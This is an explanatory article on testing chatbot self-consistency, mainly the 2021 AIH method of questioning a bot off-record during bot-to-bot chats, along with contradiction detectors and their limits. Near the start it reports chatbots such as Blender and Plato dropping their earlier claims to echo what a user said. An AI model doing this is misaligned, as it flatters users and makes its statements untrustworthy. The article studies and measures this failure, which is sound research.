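# Testing chatbot consistency by letting two chatbots talk and asking about what was said

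## Self-contradiction in chatbots and why ordinary conversation reveals little of it

A chatbot contradicts itself when it says something incompatible with what it said earlier in the same conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, give three examples from well-known chatbots of the time. Facebook's Blender told a person that it cooked only Indian food, but when the person mentioned enjoying Chinese cooking, it said it liked cooking Chinese food too. Baidu's Plato said that it had no dog but would love one. When the person then mentioned having three dogs, Plato said it had three as well: "One puppy and two Huskies." Microsoft's DialoGPT named "The Unforgiven from Metallica" when asked for its favourite films, but when asked what it thought of The Unforgiven, it said it had never heard of it.

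Blender and Plato each changed their story right after the person said something personal, and each new story matched the person's. The way a chatbot produces its replies partly explains this.

### How a chatbot comes to contradict itself

Chatbots of this kind run on a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how they produce a reply. The model takes the conversation so far, called the context, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ … wₙ and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. It then adds the user's next message to the context and repeats the process.

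This loop includes no check against a list of what the bot has claimed. Plato's "I do not" was in the context and should have made "I have three dogs" less likely, but the person's mention of their own three dogs was also in the context and made it more likely. Chance also plays a part. Li and colleagues had every chatbot draw from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, a common setting that excludes unlikely continuations but keeps moderately likely ones. A contradictory reply will therefore come up some of the time if its tokens stay in that set.

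Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. On this account, there was no fact about Plato's dogs until somebody asked, and afterwards only the text of the answer constrained Plato's later replies. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a bot can do better by writing its choice into a hidden monologue. That note is still only part of the context, however, and the bot has to keep its later replies consistent with it.

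Chatbots can also contradict themselves when they state a result before working it out. In the tests of *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), four models often did this with calculations. Sometimes the working led to a different result, and the models usually left both results in without comment.

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) measured how often a model disregards information plainly in its context. The model received a short persona (a list of sentences about the character it was to play) and ranked 31 candidate replies, ten of which contradicted the persona. When the persona sentence was about something the character had, the model ranked a contradicting reply first in 32.5% of cases, about as often as a random pick would (10 in 31). The figure was 17.6% for likes and 8.0% for personal attributes.

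That model is long obsolete, and current ones do far better, though they still fail sometimes. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), a user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then made related requests. Six of the seven models satisfied both the rule and the current request at least 90% of the time, and one did so in all 125 tests. Gemini-3.1-Pro did worst, at 62.4%. After each failure, the researchers returned to a copy of the conversation and asked the model what the rule was. In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule it had just broken; without Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figure is 27 of 32. The study tested rules set by the user rather than claims made by the bot, and keeping to a format is a different task from standing by a story about a dog. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation for most of these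 failures, that the model could no longer access the earlier text.

### What counts as a contradiction

Consistency is the absence of contradictions in the sense given at the start. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a yes-or-no task. The task is to decide whether the last of a conversation's utterances u₀, u₁, …, uₙ contradicts any earlier one and, preferably, to identify which. In one example, which takes a small inference, a bot calls itself a stay-at-home mom and, when asked how many kids it has, says that it has none yet.

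A chatbot that maintains throughout a conversation that the Sun goes round the Earth is wrong but consistent. DialoGPT's film answer is both wrong and inconsistent, because it offers a Metallica song as a film and then claims never to have heard of it. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) have people label chatbot replies, with separate labels for contradicting the bot's own earlier words, errors of fact, and errors of common sense.

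They also have a separate label for a bot that contradicts or misremembers what the user said. In an example from *CDCONV*, a collection of Chinese conversations (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a user remarks that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the bot agrees that they are beautiful. When the user then asks which season they bloom in, the bot does not know. It fails to recall the user's statement but does not contradict any of its own. Zheng and colleagues still count such cases as contradictions of the conversation's history, so their counts and those of Finch and colleagues measure slightly different things.

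A chatbot may change its mind, as people do. If it says "I told you I had no dog, but that was wrong", it has withdrawn the earlier statement and is not contradicting itself. The problem is when it reverses a statement without acknowledging the change. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation about setting up an e-reader in which the model has explained that the user must register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says the device is connected and asks whether all that remains is to choose a book. Most leading models of 2024 agreed without mentioning registration.

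Welleck and colleagues define contradiction more broadly, also counting two statements that the same character is unlikely to make, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". One person can be both, so a strict reader would not count the pair as a contradiction. The number of contradictions found therefore depends on the instructions given to whoever counts them.

The standard automated way to check whether two sentences contradict each other is natural language inference (NLI). An NLI program receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one pair from the same dataset, the premise is "I have a brother and 3 sisters" and the hypothesis is "I have a brother and four sisters", so the correct label is contradiction. With the same premise, the label would be entailment for the hypothesis "I have a brother" and neutral for a hypothesis about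 coffee.

Two of a bot's sentences are not always enough to show whether it has contradicted itself. In one conversation that Zheng and colleagues print, a bot answers "Dogs, cats" when asked which animals it likes and later says that it dislikes cats. These answers clash only because of the question before the first one. In another, a bot says that it loves rice and then, when asked about noodles, answers "I dislike!" Without the question about noodles, this would look like a reversal.

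### How much conversation it takes to find one

Before building their dataset, Zheng and colleagues inspected 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. A turn here means one utterance from the user and one from the bot, so the average conversation had about 60 utterances.

About one in thirty of the bot's replies contains a contradiction, so a developer who wants 100 cases to study needs about 3,000 replies. Somebody has to hold and then read 100 conversations of 30 exchanges each, or 6,000 utterances counting both speakers. The reader also has to compare each of the bot's replies with every earlier one in the same conversation, because any two may conflict. Thirty replies form 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), so 100 conversations contain 43,500 pairs.

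Even this is optimistic, because only 54% of the cases that Zheng and colleagues found contradicted the history of the conversation. In another 16%, the bot contradicted itself within a single reply (asked about having children, one answered "No, I only have a daughter"), and in 18% it confused its own role with the user's. The rest mostly got facts or the current time wrong. To collect 100 contradictions of the history, the developer therefore needs about 185 conversations, or some 11,000 utterances.

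Other counts are similar. Li and colleagues found half a contradiction per human conversation of about 15 turns, where a turn again appears to mean an exchange. Finch and colleagues report self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetition in about 5% of replies. In the 764 human-bot dialogues of Nie and colleagues, 381 of 8,933 utterances (4.3%) were contradictions. That rate is probably too high for ordinary chat, since the researchers told some of the workers to goad the bots and balanced the set so that half the dialogues ended in a contradiction.

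These low rates do not show that the bots were consistent. A contradiction requires two statements about the same subject, and small talk seldom returns to one it has left. If nobody mentions dogs again, there is no way to tell from the transcript whether the bot would have stood by its first answer. Li and colleagues observed that contradictions cluster where the conversation returns to facts and opinions already mentioned, particularly after a similar question.

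Even recent models do much worse in conversations that depend heavily on what was said earlier. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) studies interactive stories based on 100 films, where later events have to respect established facts and commitments. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of six models, but only 42% of its stories lasted 20 turns. It also had the lowest rate of conflict with established facts, at 40%.

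### Why one score for a whole conversation is unreliable

The traditional shortcut is to have people read a conversation and give it a single score for consistency, usually 0 or 1. Li and colleagues object that this is expensive and that readers often disagree, because they have no specific instructions and the task is too hard. A reader has to remember some thirty statements, notice that one contradicts another from ten minutes earlier, and then decide how a single contradiction in an otherwise consistent conversation should affect the score.

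The evidence that Li and colleagues cite for poor agreement between raters is weaker than they suggest. It comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), in which five people rated each of 124 conversations on ten qualities and an overall impression. Mehri and Eskenazi measured agreement by correlating each rating with the average of the others. The correlation was 0.562 for consistency and between 0.769 and 0.840 for everything else rated at the level of the whole conversation. But raters could answer "somewhat" on the other qualities and only yes or no on consistency, which Mehri and Eskenazi think probably contributed to the gap. They describe agreement overall as high. Nearly all the conversations were also rated consistent, with average ratings of 0.82 for the older chatbot Mitsuku, 0.95 for Google's Meena and 0.98 for humans. When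 almost all ratings are the same, a few different ones can lower the correlation substantially.

In a larger set of ratings, agreement on consistency was similar to agreement on other qualities. *FineD-Eval* (2022) covers 2,200 conversations from a chatbot competition, each rated as a whole. Agreement was mediocre for every quality, at 0.585 for consistency and between 0.562 and 0.577 for the ten others.

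Finch and colleagues provide a better argument for smaller judgments. They tried several methods on the same 400 conversations with four chatbots, which make six pairs. When people marked each reply as self-contradictory or not, five of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference. Two pairs did when people rated the consistency of whole conversations from 1 to 5, and one did when people chose the more consistent of two conversations. For most of the qualities studied, people also agreed better on yes-or-no labels than on ratings. But the final set of reply-by-reply labels, which covers other faults besides contradiction, took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for the whole-conversation ratings.

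The careful method is therefore slow, and most of the time goes to checking replies that contain no contradiction. Researchers can address this in two ways. First, they can replace the human speaker with a second chatbot, the partner bot, which can talk with the evaluated bot at any time and for as long as needed. This makes conversations easy to collect, but contradictions remain just as rare. Second, they can insert a question whose consistent answer is determined by what the evaluated bot said earlier. If Plato has said that it has no dog, for example, the question is whether it has one. The judge, a person or a program, then compares one answer with one earlier statement instead of searching through 435 pairs. If a human asks the questions, though, each one still takes up a tester's time. Li and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2021, which saved a large amount of human labour,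 and Zheng and colleagues later compared different kinds of question.

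## 2019–2020: chatbots talking to each other, and programs that detect contradictions

In 2019 and 2020, several research groups tried to reduce the human work in testing chatbots. Some had chatbots talk to each other instead of to a person. Others trained programs to find contradictions in a conversation, so that nobody had to read it. The 2021 method uses both ideas.

### Replacing the human speaker

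The simplest replacement for a human speaker is a copy of the chatbot itself. In such a self-chat, a program feeds each of the bot's replies back to it as the next message. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, used self-chats to predict how people would rate a bot. They began by having people chat with 12 chatbots and rate them for overall quality and four other qualities, such as fluency and empathy. This produced 565 sets of ratings. For every conversation they also computed some simple measures, including how positive the wording was, how closely each reply resembled the message before it, how often the bot asked questions and how many times the user typed "ha". Linear regression then gave each measure Mᵢ a weight λᵢ, chosen so that the total came as close as possible to the quality ratings:

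M_H = M₀ + Σ λᵢMᵢ

To score a chatbot, the researchers generated 100 self-chats of ten turns each and averaged their M_H values. They fitted the weights without that chatbot's own conversations, so its ratings could not influence its score. Across all the bots, the scores correlated with people's quality ratings at above 0.7, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. With only 12 bots, however, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

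Once people have supplied the ratings, self-play scoring needs no further human work. But the formula doesn't measure contradictions. A bot that said "I have a dog" and then "I have no dog" might even score higher on similarity, because the two sentences share most of their words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn against training a bot to raise its own score, since raising sentiment or similarity in self-chats makes the replies less varied. For training, they recommend a different partner, such as another model or a fixed copy of the bot.

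Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, also used self-chats but had people judge them. A reader sees two whole conversations side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each, and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Choosing between two speakers avoids the problem that some people give higher scores than others. The wording of the question affected how often readers agreed. The researchers tried 13 wordings, each on about 20 readers, using conversations in which one speaker was clearly better. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of readers agreed on the answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they asked readers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to name the interesting one. The final questions covered how engaging, interesting, human and knowledgeable a speaker seemed, but not how consistent.

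The researchers compared seven chatbots on how engaging they were, first in conversations with people and then in self-chats. Six of them ranked in the same order both times, but a model from the company Hugging Face fell from fourth place to last because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. Self-chats also separated the bots more clearly. Earlier studies had published ratings for nine of the pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for all nine with self-chats but for only three with human conversations. The bots probably differ more in self-chats because both speakers have the same faults and make each other worse. That helps to tell bots apart, but it can also exaggerate a fault that people would seldom notice, as apparently happened to the Hugging Face model.

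Self-chats don't require people to talk to the bots, but someone still has to read two conversations for every comparison. Facebook's developers found this practical for routine decisions. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Blender, describes using self-chats to choose between some versions of the model and saving human conversations for the final evaluation.

In a self-chat, a bot never meets its competitors. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, had different chatbots talk to each other, with 45 conversations for each pair of bots. Each conversation started from the opening exchange of a real human one. The researchers then took excerpts from the beginning, usually two, three or five exchanges long, and mixed them with excerpts from conversations between people. Readers labelled each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure". A bot won an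 excerpt if its label was better than its opponent's, where "human" beats "unsure" and "unsure" beats "bot". The win rate of bot i against bot j leaves out ties:

win rate = wins of i / (wins of i + wins of j)

Blender did best on conversations in the style of PersonaChat, a collection in which two people with assigned personas get to know each other. Its average win rate against five other bots was 75%. Ties were common, though. On another collection, DailyDialog, they made up 72% of the results for two-exchange excerpts and 81% for five-exchange ones, because readers recognised most of the bots. Readers recognised bots more often in longer excerpts. They took the best bot on DailyDialog, a version of GPT-2, for a human in 30% of the shortest excerpts and 22% of the longest. Deriu and colleagues used survival analysis, a technique from medicine, to estimate how many exchanges each bot could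 last before readers spotted it.

The Hugging Face model did badly here too, losing 77% of its decided excerpts against KVMemNN, a simpler program that selects ready-made replies. When Li, Weston and Roller had each bot talk to itself, readers preferred KVMemNN in 74% of comparisons. But when they used conversations with people, 55% of readers preferred the Hugging Face model, which had also ranked higher in ConvAI2, a chatbot competition with human testers. A bot's rank can therefore depend on whom it talks to, an effect that researchers later studied directly.

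The saving in human time is smaller than Deriu and colleagues report. Labelling one PersonaChat excerpt took 24 seconds on average, while a conversation with a bot took almost four minutes. They allow 40 labelled excerpts for each pair of bots, which take 16 minutes per pair, or 160 minutes for the ten pairs that five bots form. They estimate that human conversations with the same five bots would take 20,000 minutes, but 100 four-minute conversations with each bot take only 2,000 minutes. Forty labelled excerpts per pair are probably also too few, because the PersonaChat ranking became stable only at about 40 conversations per pair, and each conversation had three excerpts with two readers each. If the stability test used all six readings, labelling takes 96 minutes per pair, or 960 minutes for five bots, which is about half the time that human conversations would take.

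*Spot The Bot* measures contradiction only indirectly. Readers also chose which speaker was more sensible, and the instructions said an answer is not sensible if it seems "confusing, illogical, contradictory, or factually wrong". The results do not show which of these faults a reader had in mind. The excerpts are also short, which gives a bot few chances to contradict itself. In five exchanges a bot makes five utterances, which form 10 pairs that could conflict, compared with 435 pairs in 30 exchanges.

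### Replacing the human judge

Programs for natural language inference already existed, but most had been trained on text other than conversations, such as image captions. Welleck and colleagues tested one of these on Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs they had built from conversations, and it labelled only 47% of the pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

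A program generated the contradictions in this set. Workers first summarised each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). The program attached the same triples to utterances that expressed the same facts. It then labelled two sentences as entailing each other if they had the same triple. It labelled them as contradictory if their triples conflicted, such as liking and disliking cooking, or being short and being tall. It also created contradictions by replacing numbers, turning three sisters into four. The training set has 310,110 pairs, of which 110,110 are contradictions.

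The best program that Welleck and colleagues trained on these pairs, ESIM, correctly labeled 92.45% of the test pairs whose labels people had confirmed. Given the triples instead of the sentences, it was right on 99.69%, so most of its mistakes came from misidentifying the fact a sentence expressed.

The researchers then used the detector to make a chatbot more consistent. Their bot chose its replies from a list of candidates, giving each one a score sᵢ. The detector compared every candidate with every sentence of the bot's persona. If it found a contradiction, its confidence cᵢ (between 0 and 1) lowered the candidate's score:

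new score = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

Here s₁ is the highest original score and sₖ the k-th highest. With the paper's settings, λ = 1 and k = 10, a first-placed candidate drops to tenth place if the detector is certain it is a contradiction. In the prepared test, for persona sentences about things the character had, a contradicting reply came first in 9.0% of cases, down from 32.5%. The improvement was smaller in real conversation. People held 100 conversations with each version of the bot and marked replies that contradicted its persona or its earlier words. The share of marked replies fell from 23% to 19%, or from 25% to 16% after a statistical correction for how strict each person was.

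Dialogue NLI covers only personal facts that fit into a triple. Nie and colleagues had people write the contradictions for DECODE, a broader collection. A worker received part of an existing conversation between two people and added one or two utterances, so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The worker also marked the earlier utterances that it contradicted. In one example, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting, then ends by saying it sounds delicious.

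Workers first had to pass a short test, and each could write at most 20 examples, which kept the set varied. They wrote 17,713 contradictory conversations. Three other people checked some of these, and all three agreed that there was a contradiction in about 65% of the checked cases. The researchers kept the 4,121 conversations that all three agreed on for validation and testing, and used unchecked ones for training. They added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction, so a program that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

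Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using this material. Both start from RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train further to classify text. The whole-dialogue detector reads all the earlier utterances as one text, together with the last utterance uₙ, and estimates the probability that uₙ contradicts them. The utterance-pair detector compares uₙ with one earlier utterance uᵢ at a time, using only those by the same speaker, and keeps the highest probability:

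P(contradiction) = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

Either detector reports a contradiction if the probability is above 0.5. The table shows how often each was right.

| Test conversations | Whole-dialogue detector | Utterance-pair detector |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Written by people, with the contradicted statement removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |
| Between people and chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |

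The whole-dialogue detector did better on the written conversations, but apparently for the wrong reason. For the second row, the researchers deleted the earlier statement so that the last utterance no longer contradicted anything, yet the detector still reported a contradiction about two times in three. It had probably learned what people tend to write when asked to contradict a speaker, which is little help in detecting a chatbot's accidental contradictions. The utterance-pair detector has to compare two statements, and its accuracy fell much less on real conversations. But it ignores the other speaker, so it can misclassify replies such as the "I dislike!" about noodles.

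The type of training data also mattered. The same utterance-pair detector scored 75.26% on conversations with chatbots when trained on Dialogue NLI, over nine points less than when trained on DECODE. Later researchers tried to get closer to real errors by training a similar detector on contradictions produced by chatbots, as *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes.

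Even the 84.69% score is less useful than it sounds, because half of the conversations in that test ended in a contradiction. Nie and colleagues also ran the detector on every bot utterance in the full transcripts, which contained 381 contradictions. It found 74% of them, or about 283, but only 24% of its reports were correct, so it raised roughly 900 false alarms, about three for each contradiction it found. When contradictions are this rare, even a fairly accurate detector mostly flags harmless replies.

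False alarms matter less for comparing whole chatbots, because they partly average out over many replies. Across the types of bot, the detector's average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of utterances that people had marked as contradictions. A developer could therefore use the detector to rank several bots roughly, but would need to check by hand any individual errors it flagged.

The ranking also stops being reliable if the developer uses the detector to improve a bot. Nie and colleagues had Blender generate 40 possible replies at a time and used the detector to avoid contradictory ones. The share of replies that the detector flagged as contradictory fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges flagged fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. These percentages are high because half of the test cases came from points where a bot had contradicted itself.

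Researchers now often use general language models instead of programs built to detect contradictions. For example, *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-5.6-sol to decide whether two sentences conflict.

### Why combining the two was not enough

By the end of 2020, a developer could have generated thousands of self-chats and run the DECODE detector on them without human speakers or judges. But contradictions would probably have been about as rare as in conversations with people, so the detector would have produced mostly false alarms, and someone would have had to check them.

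Programs that detect contradictions could find one only if the bot happened to contradict itself. The existing bot-to-bot methods avoided this limitation by measuring general quality, which every reply gives some evidence of. Li and colleagues later criticized the detection work for this limitation and for depending on conversations with people. Their method makes the bot talk about the same thing twice.

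## 2021: inserting questions about earlier statements into a bot-to-bot conversation

In August 2021, Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, published a method called Addressing Inquiries about History (AIH). In AIH, a program interrupts a conversation between two chatbots to question one of them about what it has just said.

### The protocol

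The partner bot and the evaluated bot talk for up to 15 exchanges. If the utterances are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the partner bot's have odd numbers and the evaluated bot's have even ones, so u₂ₖ is the evaluated bot's reply in exchange k. As Li and colleagues describe it, an exchange runs like this:

1. The partner bot says something, and the evaluated bot replies with u₂ₖ.
2. A program called a tagger searches this reply for named entities, such as people, places and dates. If it finds none, the conversation continues without a question.
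3. A question generator writes one question for each entity.
4. The program picks one of these questions at random (qₖ) and puts it to the evaluated bot, which answers with rₖ.
5. The program sets the question and answer aside, and the partner bot responds to u₂ₖ as though nobody had asked anything.

The judge decides whether rₖ contradicts u₂ₖ and ignores the rest of the conversation. The judge can be a person or an NLI program.

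The tagger comes from Stanza, a free toolkit for analysing text. Stanford NLP's *NER Models* lists the 18 types of named entity that the tagger recognises in English, including people, nationalities, organisations, cities, products, events, works of art, languages, dates, sums of money and plain numbers. "Three" in "I have three dogs" therefore counts as a named entity. The tagger makes some mistakes, scoring 88.8 out of 100 on its standard English test.

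The question generator is UniLM, a language model further trained on SQuAD. SQuAD is a collection of more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each question is a phrase from the passage. During training, the generator receives a passage and a phrase from it, and learns to write a question that the phrase answers.

Li and colleagues used a ready-made question generator. *Text2Text* (Wangperawong, 2020) gives examples of its output. Given the sentence "I will go to school today to take my math exam" and the target word "math", it produced "What exam will I take?" With the target word "exam", it produced "What will I take after school?", although the exam is at school. Without a target word, it sometimes produced nonsense such as "What will my cousin's birthday?" AIH always supplies the entity as a target, which should prevent some of these failures,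 and human annotators judged about 93% of its questions appropriate.

Wangperawong's sample questions keep "I" from the original sentence. A question for a chatbot has to use "you" instead, or the bot will interpret it as being about the other speaker. Li and colleagues' printed example uses "you", but they don't explain which part of the program makes the change.

### One question worked through

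In that example, the evaluated bot says, "I would love to visit New York next year." The tagger finds two entities, "New York" and "next year". For "New York", the generator writes "Where would you like to visit next year?" The question leaves out the entity and keeps the rest of the sentence, so a consistent bot only has to supply the missing words.

The table gives four possible answers, all invented for illustration. The labels follow the definitions in the judge's training data.

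| Invented answer | Can both statements be true? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd love to visit New York." | Yes, it repeats the first | Entailment |
| "Nowhere. I don't want to travel next year." | No | Contradiction |
| "I'd like to visit Paris." | Yes, a person can want to visit both | Neutral |
| "That's a hard question!" | Yes, it makes no claim about travel | Neutral |

The automatic judge is RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of the detectors that Nie and colleagues had built. It was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Workers read a sentence and wrote three new ones about the same situation: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 labelled pairs from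 ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. None of these pairs consists of a chatbot's statement and its answer to a question.

The answer about Paris may not be a change of mind, because the bot never said that New York was the only place it wanted to see. Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022), in *What Was Your Name Again?*, removed questions of this kind when they built a similar test. If a character says that it loves cats, for example, they keep "Do you love cats?" but remove "What animal do you love?", because the character might love other animals too. AIH has no such filter, and its printed example is a question with more than one acceptable answer.

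The automatic judge also receives only the statement and the answer, not the question. That is enough to judge an answer like "I don't want to travel next year", but a bot may answer just "Nowhere", which is as unclear on its own as the "I dislike!" that Zheng and colleagues quote.

### Why the questions are off the record

AIH's questions are off-record, meaning that the program removes each question and its answer from the context before the conversation continues. In the instructions for their code, Li and colleagues tell users not to add the answers to the chatbots' contexts.

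Suppose the bot gives the invented answer "Nowhere. I don't want to travel next year", and the program leaves it in the context, which now contains two incompatible statements. Whatever the bot says next will agree with one of them. If it later mentions its plans to spend the year at home, it is following an answer that exists only because of the test. A question about that later reply might well get a consistent answer, and the earlier mistake would then improve the score. The partner bot might also ask about the change of plan, or keep returning to travel because the test had brought it up again.

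Leaving in a correct answer is also a problem, because the context then contains the same claim twice, which probably makes the bot more likely to repeat it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing its own earlier answer influences a model in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered, or gave it no advice, and asked for a final choice. In half the conditions the model's first answer was still visible, and in the other half they had replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it couldn't.

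That experiment used factual questions with two options, so its figures don't apply directly to small talk. But they suggest that if test answers stayed in the context, later questions would partly measure the effect of earlier ones. The evaluated bot's ordinary replies must stay because the test checks whether its answers are consistent with them.

The effect would also differ between chatbots, which matters for a method meant to rank them. *CAPE* (2025), a study of personality questionnaires for language models, kept earlier answers in the context and changed the order of the questions. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably. According to *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), the influence of earlier answers can vary even between releases of the same model and between system prompts (the standing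 instructions that a developer gives a model). *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that the order of survey questions can also change people's answers dramatically. A program can delete the last question from a chatbot's context, which an interviewer can't do with a person's memory.

Researchers now use the same rule in much longer interactions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in programming sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. They copied the context at 12 points in that session, asked the copies their questions, and then discarded the copies. They argue that asking within the session would have altered the state they wanted to measure. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a test of personal assistants that restores a fresh copy for every question, so no question can influence another.

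Researchers can also ask more off-record questions after a conversation has ended. In the simulated group discussions of *Believed but Not Said* (2026), the answers to private questions never entered the chat. The researchers could therefore use the saved logs to rebuild what each model had received and repeat a question with different instructions, without rerunning the discussion. They checked 8,840 randomly chosen questions, and the rebuilt text matched the original every time. A developer with saved AIH conversations could test a better question generator on them in the same way.

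The rule makes the test less like real use. When a person asks a chatbot about something it said earlier, the answer stays in the conversation, and if it is wrong, the bot may build on it in later replies. AIH counts the wrong answer once and then deletes it, so its score doesn't include later errors that the answer might have caused.

### From answers to a contradiction rate

For each question, the automatic judge calculates a contradiction score from the answer and the earlier statement:

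yₖ = f(rₖ, u₂ₖ)

Here f is the NLI program, and yₖ is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the label "contradiction". A threshold τ turns the score into a decision:

cₖ = 1 if yₖ > τ, and 0 otherwise

Li and colleagues set τ at 0.15, which agreed best with human judgments among the four values they report. This threshold is low, since the most likely of the three labels always has a probability of at least a third. If the program gives an answer 0.60 for entailment, 0.24 for neutral and 0.16 for contradiction, AIH counts it as a contradiction, even though entailment has almost four times the probability. When humans judge the answers, there is no threshold, and cₖ is the majority decision.

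The next step is to calculate a contradiction rate for bot Bⱼ in its conversations with partner Bᵢ. The printed formula is:

Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σ cₖ, summed from k = 1 to m

The paper uses M for two different things, the number of conversations collected for a pair of bots and the total number of questions in them. It defines m as the number of questions in a single conversation. Taken literally, with M as the number of questions, the formula divides the contradictions in one conversation by the questions in all of them. If a pair held 200 conversations with five questions each, M would be 1,000 and the rate could never exceed 0.005. The intended calculation is almost certainly this:

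Cᵢⱼ = contradictory answers by Bⱼ to questions asked while it talked with Bᵢ ÷ all questions asked of Bⱼ while it talked with Bᵢ

The published numbers fit this version. In conversations with Plato, Blender received 6.54 questions on average and gave 2.82 contradictory answers. Dividing 2.82 by 6.54 gives 0.431, the rate that Li and colleagues report.

A bot's overall score is the average of its rates with all N partners:

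Cⱼ = (1/N) Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed from i = 1 to N

The bot with the lowest Cⱼ ranks as the most consistent. AIH weights every partner equally, however many questions its conversations produced, so a partner that happens to prompt many questions can't dominate the score. Suppose a bot contradicts itself on 10 of 100 questions with one partner and on 90 of 300 with another. The rates are 0.10 and 0.30, so its AIH score is 0.20, whereas pooling all 400 questions would give 0.25. The partners include a copy of the evaluated bot, so with four chatbots in the 2021 experiments, self-chat made up a quarter of the weight in each score.

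The rate is a share of the questions asked, so a chatbot doesn't score worse just for mentioning more names and numbers. But its score is less precise if it mentions few, because it is asked fewer questions. Blender received an average of 6.37 questions per conversation and DialoGPT 2.13, so 200 conversations with one partner yield roughly 1,270 questions for Blender and 430 for DialoGPT.

### What the design misses

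Every question concerns the reply that the bot has just given, which is when consistency is easiest. The chatbots of 2021 still failed often, and human judges found contradictions in 37% of the answers on average. A recent model would probably do much better. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when it could see its first answer and received no advice. A bot might therefore get a nearly perfect score from AIH and still contradict itself fifty turns later. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of self-chat.

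The program could also save the statement about New York and ask an off-record question about it ten exchanges later, without disturbing the conversation. Lotfi and colleagues asked their questions either directly after a statement or two turns later, but left the effect of this distance for future work.

AIH also never compares the bot's ordinary replies with each other, so with fifteen replies, 105 pairs go unchecked. The judge compares each reply only with an answer that the bot gives because a question was inserted. The contradiction rate therefore measures how reliably a bot can repeat what it has just said, not how often a user would come across a contradiction.

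The three examples that Li and colleagues use to introduce the problem illustrate this. When Blender says that it only cooks Indian food, AIH asks about "Indian" because it counts as a nationality. But AIH asks immediately, before the other speaker has mentioned Chinese cooking, so Blender will probably say "Indian" again. When Blender later claims to like cooking Chinese food too, AIH asks about Chinese food and compares the answer only with that latest claim. Plato's statement that it has no dog contains no entity, so AIH doesn't ask about it. Plato's later claim to have three dogs does contain an entity, "three", but if Plato repeats that number when asked, its answer is consistent with the claim. Only DialoGPT's mistake is the kind that AIH is well placed to catch, because it came in the next reply.

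The tagger passes over statements that don't name an entity, such as the one about Plato's missing dog. It also misses "I'm married", "I hate cooking" and "I prefer cats", all of which a chatbot might later deny. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only contradictions about entities. The question generator has a similar gap because it was trained on questions whose answers are phrases in a text, so it generates questions about what, where, who and when. It is not suited to generating "Do you have a dog?", since the answer "no" is usually not a phrase in the original statement.

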